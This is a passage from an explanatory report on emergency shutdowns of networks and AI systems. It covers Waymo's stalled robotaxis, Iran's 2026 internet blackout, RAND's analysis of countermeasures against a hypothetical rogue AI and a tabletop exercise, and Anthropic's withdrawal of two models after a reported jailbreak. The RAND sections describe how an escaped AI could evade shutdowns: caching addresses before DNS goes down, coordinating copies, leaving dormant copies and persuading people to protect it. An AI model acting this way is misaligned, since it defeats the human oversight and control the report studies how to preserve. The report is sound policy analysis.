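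Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". More operators would help with the backlog only if the cars could reach them. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blamed the number of requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker might have to move them in a particular order.

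The city could not suspend Waymo's service and struggled to reach the company. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that officials finally made contact after Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, says that Lurie demanded a halt and Waymo complied. Waymo's filing describes the suspension as the company's own response to conditions on the streets. Lurie's demand may have hastened a decision the company was already considering.

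Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves, and people had to retrieve more than 60 of them. Like the aircraft in 2001, the cars needed a working control system to stop in a safe place. The cars waited as the company had designed them to, and most drove on once they could, so this was not a loss of control.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. From July 2026, a state law also required operators to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. But according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area at the city's fireworks show on 4 July, and others stopped in traffic lanes. Some reportedly ran out of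 battery, and the tow trucks took hours to get through the same congestion.

After talks with the mayor's office, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of expected storms and coastal flooding, as Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. Several of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. Stopping early gives the company time to park its cars out of the way and warn customers. San Francisco could manage without Waymo's cars for a few days because its buses, ordinary taxis and private cars still had drivers.

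## Iran's internet shutdown of 2026

Iran's government disconnected the country from the global internet for part of January 2026 and again on 28 February. The second time, most of the country's roughly 90 million people lost access for nearly three months. The government was responding to protests and then to a war, and AI played no part. By the definitions given earlier, this was mostly isolation, because a domestic network kept running, though people usually call it an internet shutdown.

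### Two cuts in five months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | During nationwide protests, the government cuts off the internet and much of the telephone service |
| 18–27 January | Access returns in stages, mostly to approved sites |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, and the government cuts the connection again |
| 8 April | The two sides agree a ceasefire, but the cut continues |
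| 25 May | President Masoud Pezeshkian orders the reopening of the internet |
| 26 May | Access partly returns |

Several independent measurements show that the second cut was almost complete. SBS (2026) reported that NetBlocks, a British monitoring group, put connectivity at about 1% of its pre-war level. Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles traffic for many of the world's websites, recorded a fall to well under 1%. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans of the whole internet and found that the number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the January cut to about 10,000 in late March.

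Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports NetBlocks' figure for the length of the shutdown as 2,093 hours, or 87 days and five hours. This fits Cloudflare's times for the start of the shutdown and the return of traffic. News reports of 88 days count both the first and last day, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because their scans don't show the full collapse until 1 March. The January shutdown lasted about 10 days if it ended with the first signs of recovery, or about 20 if it ended with the wider return.

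On 5 April, the 37th day of the second cut, NetBlocks declared it the longest nationwide shutdown on record. According to Oman Observer's *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026), NetBlocks excluded longer shutdowns that were regional or intermittent, and North Korea, which never connected to the global internet. The record is open to dispute because Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, an analysis for the network company Kentik, calls the cut the longest since Libya's in 2011, which lasted nearly six months. However, Iran's population is about 15 times what Libya's was then.

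The government said both cuts were for national security. In February it cited espionage, surveillance and cyberattacks, and its communications ministry said the January cut had reduced attacks from abroad. That is plausible, since blocking nearly all foreign traffic also blocks most foreign attackers. But the second cut continued for 48 days after the ceasefire, and in March a government spokesperson said access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Madory thinks the main purpose was to isolate citizens and conceal atrocities.

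### How the state closed the gateway

Most of Iran's international traffic passes through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, a state body. A second gateway, at a research institute, mainly serves universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the government also controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. Officials therefore needed the cooperation of very few people to disconnect the country.

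There are two main ways to close such a gateway. Network operators announce which internet addresses they can deliver data to, and operators elsewhere use these announcements to choose a route. If Iran withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world has no route to Iranian addresses. Iran partly used this method in 2019, when the share of its address blocks with a route fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 it used the second method, leaving most of the announcements in place while equipment at the gateway discarded the data.

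The second method is harder to detect, since the country still looks connected on a monitor that checks only the announcements. It also lets officials make exceptions, and they can reopen the connection quickly because other operators still have their routes. On 8 January, traffic fell almost to zero in a little over two hours. Between 7 and 16 January, the number of visible computers fell by 94–99% on state, commercial and mobile networks, which suggests one central action rather than separate decisions by each company.

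The government could keep the connection closed for so long partly because it had spent years building the National Information Network, which links computers inside Iran without using the global internet. In January it initially cut this network too, along with landlines and privileged mobile accounts. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA, cites a digital rights group that thought the operation looked rushed, so the government may have disabled its own fallback in haste.

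Iran did not cut its domestic network again during the war. Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that the network worked throughout, and Ynet says that it carried banking and local messaging. It was slow and offered only a few basic services, but these made a long internet shutdown easier to sustain.

### Exceptions and satellite links

Officials and their allies kept full access through "white SIM cards", which bypassed the restrictions. State-backed mobile operators later sold a service called Internet Pro to a limited group. IPinfo, a company that tracks internet addresses, lists academics, registered freelancers and holders of commercial cards among those eligible for special access. Madory found that the permitted traffic grew slowly during the second cut. He argues that each exception relieved some of the pressure on the government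 to end the cut.

Others used Starlink, a satellite service that does not pass through the state gateway. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since 2022. If ten people shared each terminal (an invented figure), about half a million people, roughly 0.6% of the population, could have connected. The terminals are illegal and their dishes are easy to spot. In January the government also jammed the signals, which destroyed up to 80% of the data in some areas but had little or no effect in others.

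Even this small leak worried the authorities. A deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warned that "in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity", according to Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026). Cutting electricity would do far more damage than closing the gateway, and a terminal with a battery or generator would still work.

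Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some of the apparent leaks came from networks that were listed as Iranian but reached the world through foreign providers and had never depended on the gateway. One of these networks belonged to the cloud company ArvanCloud. After the reopening, their scans also showed about three million extra computers, but most of these were false replies that equipment at the gateway sent on behalf of empty addresses. Anyone checking from abroad whether a national cut had worked would need more than one kind of measurement.

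### Hospitals, payments and emergency calls

The January cut was probably worse for emergency communication. Prakash (2026) estimated in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* that 92 million people were offline, with limited access to telephones and text messages. IODA reported that landline calls worked only intermittently. Some people must have struggled to call an ambulance, but network measurements made abroad cannot show how many.

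Those measurements also reveal little about hospitals. During the war, a hospital with its records on a server in Iran could in principle have opened them over the domestic network, whereas the Irish hospitals had lost their own servers. The Iranian hospital would still have lost contact with specialists abroad and perhaps remote support from equipment makers. In early January, when the domestic network was down too, hospitals may have been unable to send each other scans or test results.

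Iran had no missile alert system during the war. A crowdsourced website and app called Mahsa Alert offered warnings, but people without a connection would have had trouble receiving them.

Domestic payments kept working better than foreign communications, although there were 185 million fewer electronic transactions in January. Online businesses suffered most. A trade association's head said online sales fell by 80% during the January cut. The government later acknowledged that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026). The government denied that the cut had caused job losses and said traders who used Instagram had moved to local apps such as Rubika. Traders replied that these apps reached far fewer customers.

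These losses are hard to separate from those caused by the violence. Shops had closed in protest before the January cut, the currency was collapsing, and in March air strikes also kept people at home. The cut clearly caused the loss of Instagram customers, but much of the fall in card payments may have had other causes.

SBS reported that thousands of people died during the January protests, and Ynet cited Western estimates of tens of thousands. These people died in the crackdown, so the death toll does not measure the harm of losing internet access. The blackout may have contributed by making killings easier to hide, as human rights groups argue, but no one can say how many people would have lived if the internet had stayed on. A study of hospital deaths like the one on American ransomware attacks would be very hard to carry out because hospitals were also treating the wounded.

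### Estimates of the economic cost

| Source of estimate | Cost per day | Same rate over 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sattar Hashemi, communications minister | $35.7 million | $3.1 billion |
| NetBlocks | Up to $37 million | $3.2 billion |
| Afshin Kolahi, direct costs only | $30–40 million | $2.6–3.5 billion |
| Afshin Kolahi, with indirect costs | $70–80 million | $6.1–7.0 billion |

NetBlocks estimates the cost of a shutdown with a calculator based on a method from the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. The calculator starts with the size of the economy, estimates the share that depends on the internet, and multiplies by the length of the shutdown. This is quick and makes countries easy to compare, but it does not measure what any business lost.

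Kolahi's April estimate of the total cost roughly doubles when it includes indirect as well as direct costs. Direct costs are losses such as missed online sales. Indirect costs are the effects on other businesses, for example when a shop that has lost its customers stops ordering from its suppliers.

Estimates can differ for other reasons too. A purchase made a month late is not a complete loss, and a sale that moves to a domestic app may not be a loss to the economy at all. Dollar figures also depend on the exchange rate, which was changing fast. The daily cost probably changed over time as well. Some businesses adapted, while others ran out of money and closed, so their losses continued after the connection returned. The totals in the table's last column are therefore only rough guides.

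If *C* in the decision rule is $3.2 billion and the chance of harm is 10%, even a shutdown that was certain to work would be justified only if the harm would cost more than $32 billion. This calculation leaves out the loss of people's freedom to communicate.

The disruption also continued after 26 May. That evening NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of normal, but Cloudflare found that traffic had reached only 40% of its highest level that year. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) explains that NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, while traffic is the amount of data people exchange. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors internet restrictions in Iran, concluded that the authorities had reopened the gateways but still severely limited how much data could pass through. The president evidently did not have full control over the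 internet's return. After complaints, a court halted his order to restore it, according to VOA, and the Revolutionary Guards also opposed the order.

### Egypt's five days offline

Egypt's government made a similar cut during the protests of January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers withdrew their route announcements within minutes of each other. The government had ordered them to disconnect. Vodafone, which ran one of the mobile networks, said Egyptian law obliged it to comply. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for another three days. The government restored access on 2 February, after about five days. The OECD estimated direct costs of at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. This estimate includes lost revenue from blocked internet and telephone services but not losses in tourism, online trade and other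 industries, so it is not comparable with the estimates for Iran.

### Using a national gateway for safety

Iran's experience shows that a government can disconnect a large country in hours and keep it disconnected for months if it controls a few gateways and has a working domestic network. This would be much harder in countries with many private international connections, because their governments would have to identify every operator and get each to comply. Disconnecting all countries at once, the subject of RAND's study, would be harder still.

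A shutdown done for safety would also need to be more complete. Iran's government wanted to stop most people from communicating, and it could largely succeed while 1% of the traffic continued. If the danger were a self-copying program, a single open connection might be enough for it to spread. Such a program could use the white SIM cards, the approved businesses' connections or Starlink.

In Iran, the network itself was not attacking anyone. If a dangerous program were already running on Iranian computers, it could still move through the domestic network after officials closed the gateway. Officials would then have to switch off that network too, and lose the banking and messaging that had made a long shutdown bearable.

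### The risk of repression

Civil liberties groups object that any government able to disconnect a country for safety can also do it to silence people. Critics raised this objection in 2010 to US proposals for emergency powers over the internet. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) reports that the United Nations considers cutting off internet access a violation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their stated goals.

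Iran's record supports the objection. Its government promoted the National Information Network partly as a cybersecurity measure, then used it to sustain two blackouts. The restrictions have outlasted the emergency. The government has since admitted to deliberately slowing the internet, and RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* describes a proposal to limit access further.

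Supporters of an emergency power can reply that safeguards would limit its use. A law could restrict the power to specific technical threats, require a judge to approve each order, and make the order expire after a few days unless the legislature renewed it. It could also protect emergency calls and forbid exemptions for politicians, so that they would lose service too and have a reason to restore it.

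These safeguards might work in a country with independent courts and a free press, but they would offer little protection under a government that ignores its own laws, or after a change of government, because the equipment would still be there. A safer approach is to limit what the equipment can do. If hospitals, power companies and water plants can each disconnect from the internet and keep working, a government can protect them without building a switch that also disconnects everyone else.

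## RAND's study of a global internet shutdown

Iran's government could disconnect one country because it controlled a few gateways. No government has tried to disconnect the whole world, so researchers have to judge from the internet's structure whether it is possible. Vermeer (2025) did this for the RAND Corporation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

The hypothetical AI in his paper has escaped human control and has spread, or is about to spread, to computers around the world. It can affect machinery as well as software, can survive without people to maintain it, and threatens human life and the American government on a catastrophic scale. In this scenario the authorities already know all this, so Vermeer sets aside Wiener's problem of noticing the danger in time. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he said he considered an AI catastrophe on the scale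 of human extinction unlikely, but thought losing control of an AI system was likely enough to prepare for.

Vermeer examined an internet shutdown, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and the release of another AI program to fight the dangerous one. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might start alone and at short notice. He left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating parts of a network. He thinks the measures he left out are probably critical to any response, so his doubts about global measures do not extend to every kind of disconnection. The paper is a preliminary analysis of published research and includes no experiments or simulations.

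Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained to USA Today why people might consider something as drastic as a global shutdown. An AI agent combines a model with a *harness*, the program that supplies the model's memory and instructions. If one company cuts off the agent's access to its model, the harness can switch to another company's. A harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere. Nguyen therefore thought that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop a rogue agent, but Vermeer's analysis suggests that even this might fail.

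### Routes, names and cables

The internet has no central switch. A government could try to disrupt the routes that data takes, the system that turns website names into addresses, the physical connections between networks, or all three together.

In the first method, internet providers around the world would withdraw their route announcements, as Egypt's providers did in 2011. Vermeer estimates that there are about 200,000 networks, but those of a small group of very large companies, known as *Tier 1 providers*, form the backbone that connects the rest. If these providers all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable.

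To shut down the global internet this way, the United States would have to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once. Nobody publishes a definitive list of them, and most are probably based in other countries. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. Vox points out that a routing error took Facebook offline in 2021, but that was one company's network. The U.S. government might be able to compel American providers to withdraw their routing announcements, which could isolate the United States from the rest of the world but would not stop traffic elsewhere.

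A newer security system would concentrate control over routing. Networks that use it check each other's announcements against digital certificates, which depend on five regional registries. But few networks have adopted it. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested it. If more networks adopt it, routing will be safer from ordinary attackers but somewhat easier for a government to shut down.

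The *domain name system* (DNS), which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use, looks more promising at first. It has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical target, although an organisation based in the United States would not necessarily have to obey an order to shut down its servers.

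Shutting down the root servers would take about a day to stop most lookups, because other servers keep copies of the information they supply. Some network administrators could carry on for longer with their own copies. An AI could use that day to save the addresses it needed, if it had not already done so, and then connect to them directly without using names. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", and losing it would probably hinder people more than it would hinder a capable AI.

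Disconnecting the physical links would be harder for an AI to evade but also much harder to do. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 *internet exchange points*, buildings where many companies connect their equipment. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Disconnecting them all would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Even then, satellites and the private links of large technology companies would carry some data.

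Disabling a few exchange points and groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic, because so much of it passes through them. Vermeer expects this to slow a rogue AI's communications without stopping them. How much that would help depends on what the AI needs to send. If its files took up one terabyte (an invented figure), it could copy itself in 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, but would need about 22 hours over a satellite link a thousand times slower. A short instruction to an existing copy, or a harness of 30 lines, would still arrive almost at once. Slower links could therefore delay the spread of a large model considerably, but they would do much less to stop its copies from coordinating.

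None of these methods would remove the AI from computers it had already reached. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights and telephones in Hawaii, according to Vox. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how many computers this would disable, partly because some buildings would shield them. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the field tenfold. The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the data centres they were meant to disable, and other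 nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks cutting the power to known targets would probably be better.

Vermeer also considers releasing AI programs that would either use up the computing power a rogue AI needs or find and delete its copies. Such a program would have to be as good at breaking into computers as the rogue AI. If people controlled it tightly, it might be too weak to win, but if they gave it more freedom, they might lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than a shutdown or a pulse, but calls it highly speculative. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox he was even more sceptical. A program that deletes copies would also need a network to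 reach them, so a shutdown could block it.

### Would a shutdown hurt people more than the AI?

The strongest objection to a shutdown, if one were possible, is that people rely on the internet too. The connections that would let copies of an AI coordinate also serve industrial control systems, banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces. Vermeer argues, in discussing the electromagnetic pulse, that attacking shared infrastructure makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to survive and fight back. The same test applies to an internet shutdown, which could make the AI harder to defeat as well as cause the ruin that Kaczynski feared.

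The decision rule given earlier leaves this out, because it assumes that a failed cut costs money but does not make the original harm more likely. Let *r* be the chance of harm after a failed cut. The rule then becomes to cut when

[*p* − (1 − *q*) × *r*] × *L* > *C*.

If *r* equals *p*, this is the same as the original rule. If *r* is much larger than *p*, the expression in square brackets can be negative, and then no loss is large enough to justify the cut.

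Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 50% and a shutdown has a 20% chance of preventing it. The shutdown makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe after a failed attempt would be below 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If losing the internet hampered the response enough to raise that chance to 70%, the shutdown would increase the expected loss even if it did no other harm. A small chance of success is therefore not enough to justify a shutdown, even when people face extinction. If the shutdown had a 60% chance of success, it would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe even if failure made catastrophe certain.

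Nobody can supply real values for these numbers, but several considerations favour a shutdown more than Vermeer's discussion suggests. If the AI has already taken over much of the network, people can no longer rely on the network and lose less by switching it off. The harm from a shutdown should then be measured against the damaged service they still have, rather than a normally working internet.

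People can also do a lot without the internet, as the Irish hospitals did in 2021. If an AI's copies lost contact with each other, each would have to act alone, with whatever computers and machines it already controlled.

How much a shutdown would weaken the AI depends heavily on what the AI can do. Vermeer assumes it can survive without human maintainers and find its own routes around a damaged network. A less capable AI might need to rent computing power online or send instructions to people who act on its behalf. A shutdown could cripple it, but much less destructive measures might also stop it. A global shutdown would therefore be most useful against an AI that had spread too widely for local measures but still relied heavily on the internet, and nobody knows whether such a system is likely.

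A longer shutdown would probably favour the AI. For the first few days, people can rely on the food in shops and the fuel in storage. After that, companies that cannot place orders or make payments may have nothing left to deliver, while the AI's copies can keep running for as long as their computers have electricity. A short shutdown could still be worthwhile if people planned to use it for a specific job, such as repairing the flaw the AI was using to spread. Without such a plan, they would gain little from the delay.

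### Disconnecting one region

A partial shutdown does less harm and leaves other places able to help. Vermeer excluded local measures from his analysis, but he concluded that governments should prepare rapid local, regional and national responses with their partners, since global action by one country would probably fail. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems can run on computers outside American jurisdiction. She thought emergency shutdowns at different levels could help with some dangers, but no single switch would deal with all of them.

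Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks possible responses by severity. The mildest measures against an AI that deliberately resists control include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More serious incidents would call for splitting or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most extreme cases, governments would shut down power and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on his work, so his broad agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

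Disconnecting a region from the global internet works best before the AI has spread there. A country that disconnects in time can keep its own networks usable and later help its neighbours. Once the AI has copies on both sides of the border, disconnecting separates the copies but doesn't stop them.

Officials could in principle clean one region at a time and reconnect it only to other clean regions. Gruetzemacher warns that if they relax the restrictions before removing the threat, they will face the same problem again. A rogue AI might leave inactive copies on scattered devices, or persuade people to protect it. Officials would have to decide when a region was clean enough to reconnect, while businesses and households pressed them to hurry.

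A partial cut is more likely to work against accidents in which no AI is trying to resist. Gruetzemacher gives the example of automated systems that compete for electricity or money so quickly that nobody can intervene. Breaking the connection between the systems may stop them immediately. He therefore recommends automatic *circuit breakers*, similar to the rules that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast.

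A partial cut therefore avoids some of the harm of a global shutdown, but a region's hospitals or water plants may still rely on a login service or data centre outside its borders. Gruetzemacher argues that backup power and reserves of food and medicine would make leaders more willing to order a cut, because they would expect it to do less harm. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how leaders would decide.

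### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used role-play to study how officials might decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each run, between 11 and 14 players took the roles of members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a senior group that advises the American president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

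In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers had targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible, and the response they preferred depended on whom they suspected.

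| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly prepare for a conflict with China while asking China to help contain an AI, so misidentifying the attacker could itself be dangerous. Players in every run wanted the government to be able to identify attackers faster.

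The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, meaning ones that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term is a little optimistic for isolating a data centre, because customers would lose their services even if the data centre turned out not to be compromised.

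Players in every run were interested in shutting down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could shut them all down. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know what harm their emergency measures would do. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive action.

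The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate. Players in all four runs wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

All four groups wanted backups for services such as finance, food supply and health care, and a way to contact China that the two governments had set up beforehand. Players in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications, so they would need secure ones to organise any response. Players in two runs discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country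 needed.

Smith and colleagues do not report that any group recommended shutting down the global internet, and they give no count of who supported each measure. The players may have preferred targeted cuts because they thought a wider shutdown would do too much harm, or because they did not believe the government could carry one out. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would want to know before a cut than of whether they would order one.

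Four runs are too few to show how often a real committee would choose a particular response. The players had two hours and no preparation, discussed options the organisers had supplied, and would not face the consequences of their decisions. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Many players already worked on or had an interest in AI policy, so they may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than other officials would. According to Girven, who described RAND's wider programme of 52 runs across nine scenarios, the purpose was to prepare for such crises rather than predict them.

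The uncertainty in the first turn also seems to arise in other scenarios. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. An agreed trigger could save that time, but it could also lead to an unnecessary shutdown if officials set it too low. At Colonial Pipeline, the supervisor did not need to know who the attackers were, because he already had the authority to stop the pipeline and stopping it made sense whoever they were.

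Disconnecting a dangerous system poses little technical difficulty when it is in a single building or data centre. Vermeer told USA Today in September 2026 that such a cut "could be trivially easy", but he doubted that an operator would make it, partly because of liability. Shutting down a data centre interrupts every customer's work and exposes the company to complaints and legal claims. If the company is not liable for the harm caused by leaving the system on, it may have no rational reason to switch it off. Vermeer also thought government officials would find it harder than the operator to act quickly and be confident that a shutdown was needed.

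In the invented example given earlier, the company would bear $500 million of the $3 billion loss and a cut would cost it $250 million, so it would wait until the chance of harm exceeded 50%. If it were liable for the whole loss, a cut would be worthwhile for it once the chance exceeded about 8%. That is slightly below the 10% threshold for society as a whole, because other people would still bear $50 million of the cost of the cut.

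## Stopping AI models and agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two companies had to stop AI systems that ran in data centres. Vermeer considers such systems technically easy to switch off. Anthropic withdrew two of its models from every user on the evening it received a government order. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked another company until a week after the attack ended.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

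Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Within days, Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way to get past its safeguards.

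On Friday 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

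Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Similarly, Colonial Pipeline had stopped its whole system because its staff could not quickly tell which parts were safe to keep running. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already been able to check citizenship. But its resellers and business customers would have had to check their own users too.

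Anthropic apparently took a few hours to withdraw the models. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's service notice, is timestamped 8:50 p.m., but the models may have stopped answering before or after that.

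The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said officials first contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. that day. White House sources told Politico that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a full day and refused, according to Omni's *Källa*. In both versions, Anthropic asked about the threat first and left the models running until the legal order came. It had commercial reasons to do so, since it had just launched the models and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. But it also thought the danger was minor, so the episode does not show what Anthropic would have done if its own staff had been alarmed.

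On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

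In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and future releases (Lutnick's letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*). Anthropic also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99% of cases, it blocked the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

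The order probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. In the decision rule given earlier, *q*, the chance that the cut works, would then have been close to zero for that technique. Officials may have been more worried about a broader jailbreak that would give attackers the model's full abilities, but Anthropic knew of none when the models returned.

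### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, and most customers fell back on them. New sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed them. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8 the same night, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

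One customer, Legion, which builds tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It employs Canadian developers in Canada and described the harm from losing access as "immediate" and "irreparable", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had used Fable 5 for three days at most and still had the other models, so the harm may be hard to prove. It also argued that the government had exceeded its legal authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives that argument some support, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, did not count as an export.

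Security teams probably lost more. On 14 June, more than 100 technology executives asked the government to lift the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. A flaw that stays hidden for two more weeks may do no harm or may let someone into a hospital's network, so this loss is very hard to measure.

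No hospital, utility or transport operator is known to have lost a service because of the withdrawal. Nadia Kadhim, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, warned that the withdrawal could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Europe. Forrester thought it was unlikely to affect businesses substantially because most had not had time to build the new models into their products.

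A withdrawal after a year of use could be much more disruptive. Forrester advises companies to list every task that relies on a particular model and test a substitute in advance, since it may behave differently. It also warns that the law may forbid a supplier from giving notice of a withdrawal.

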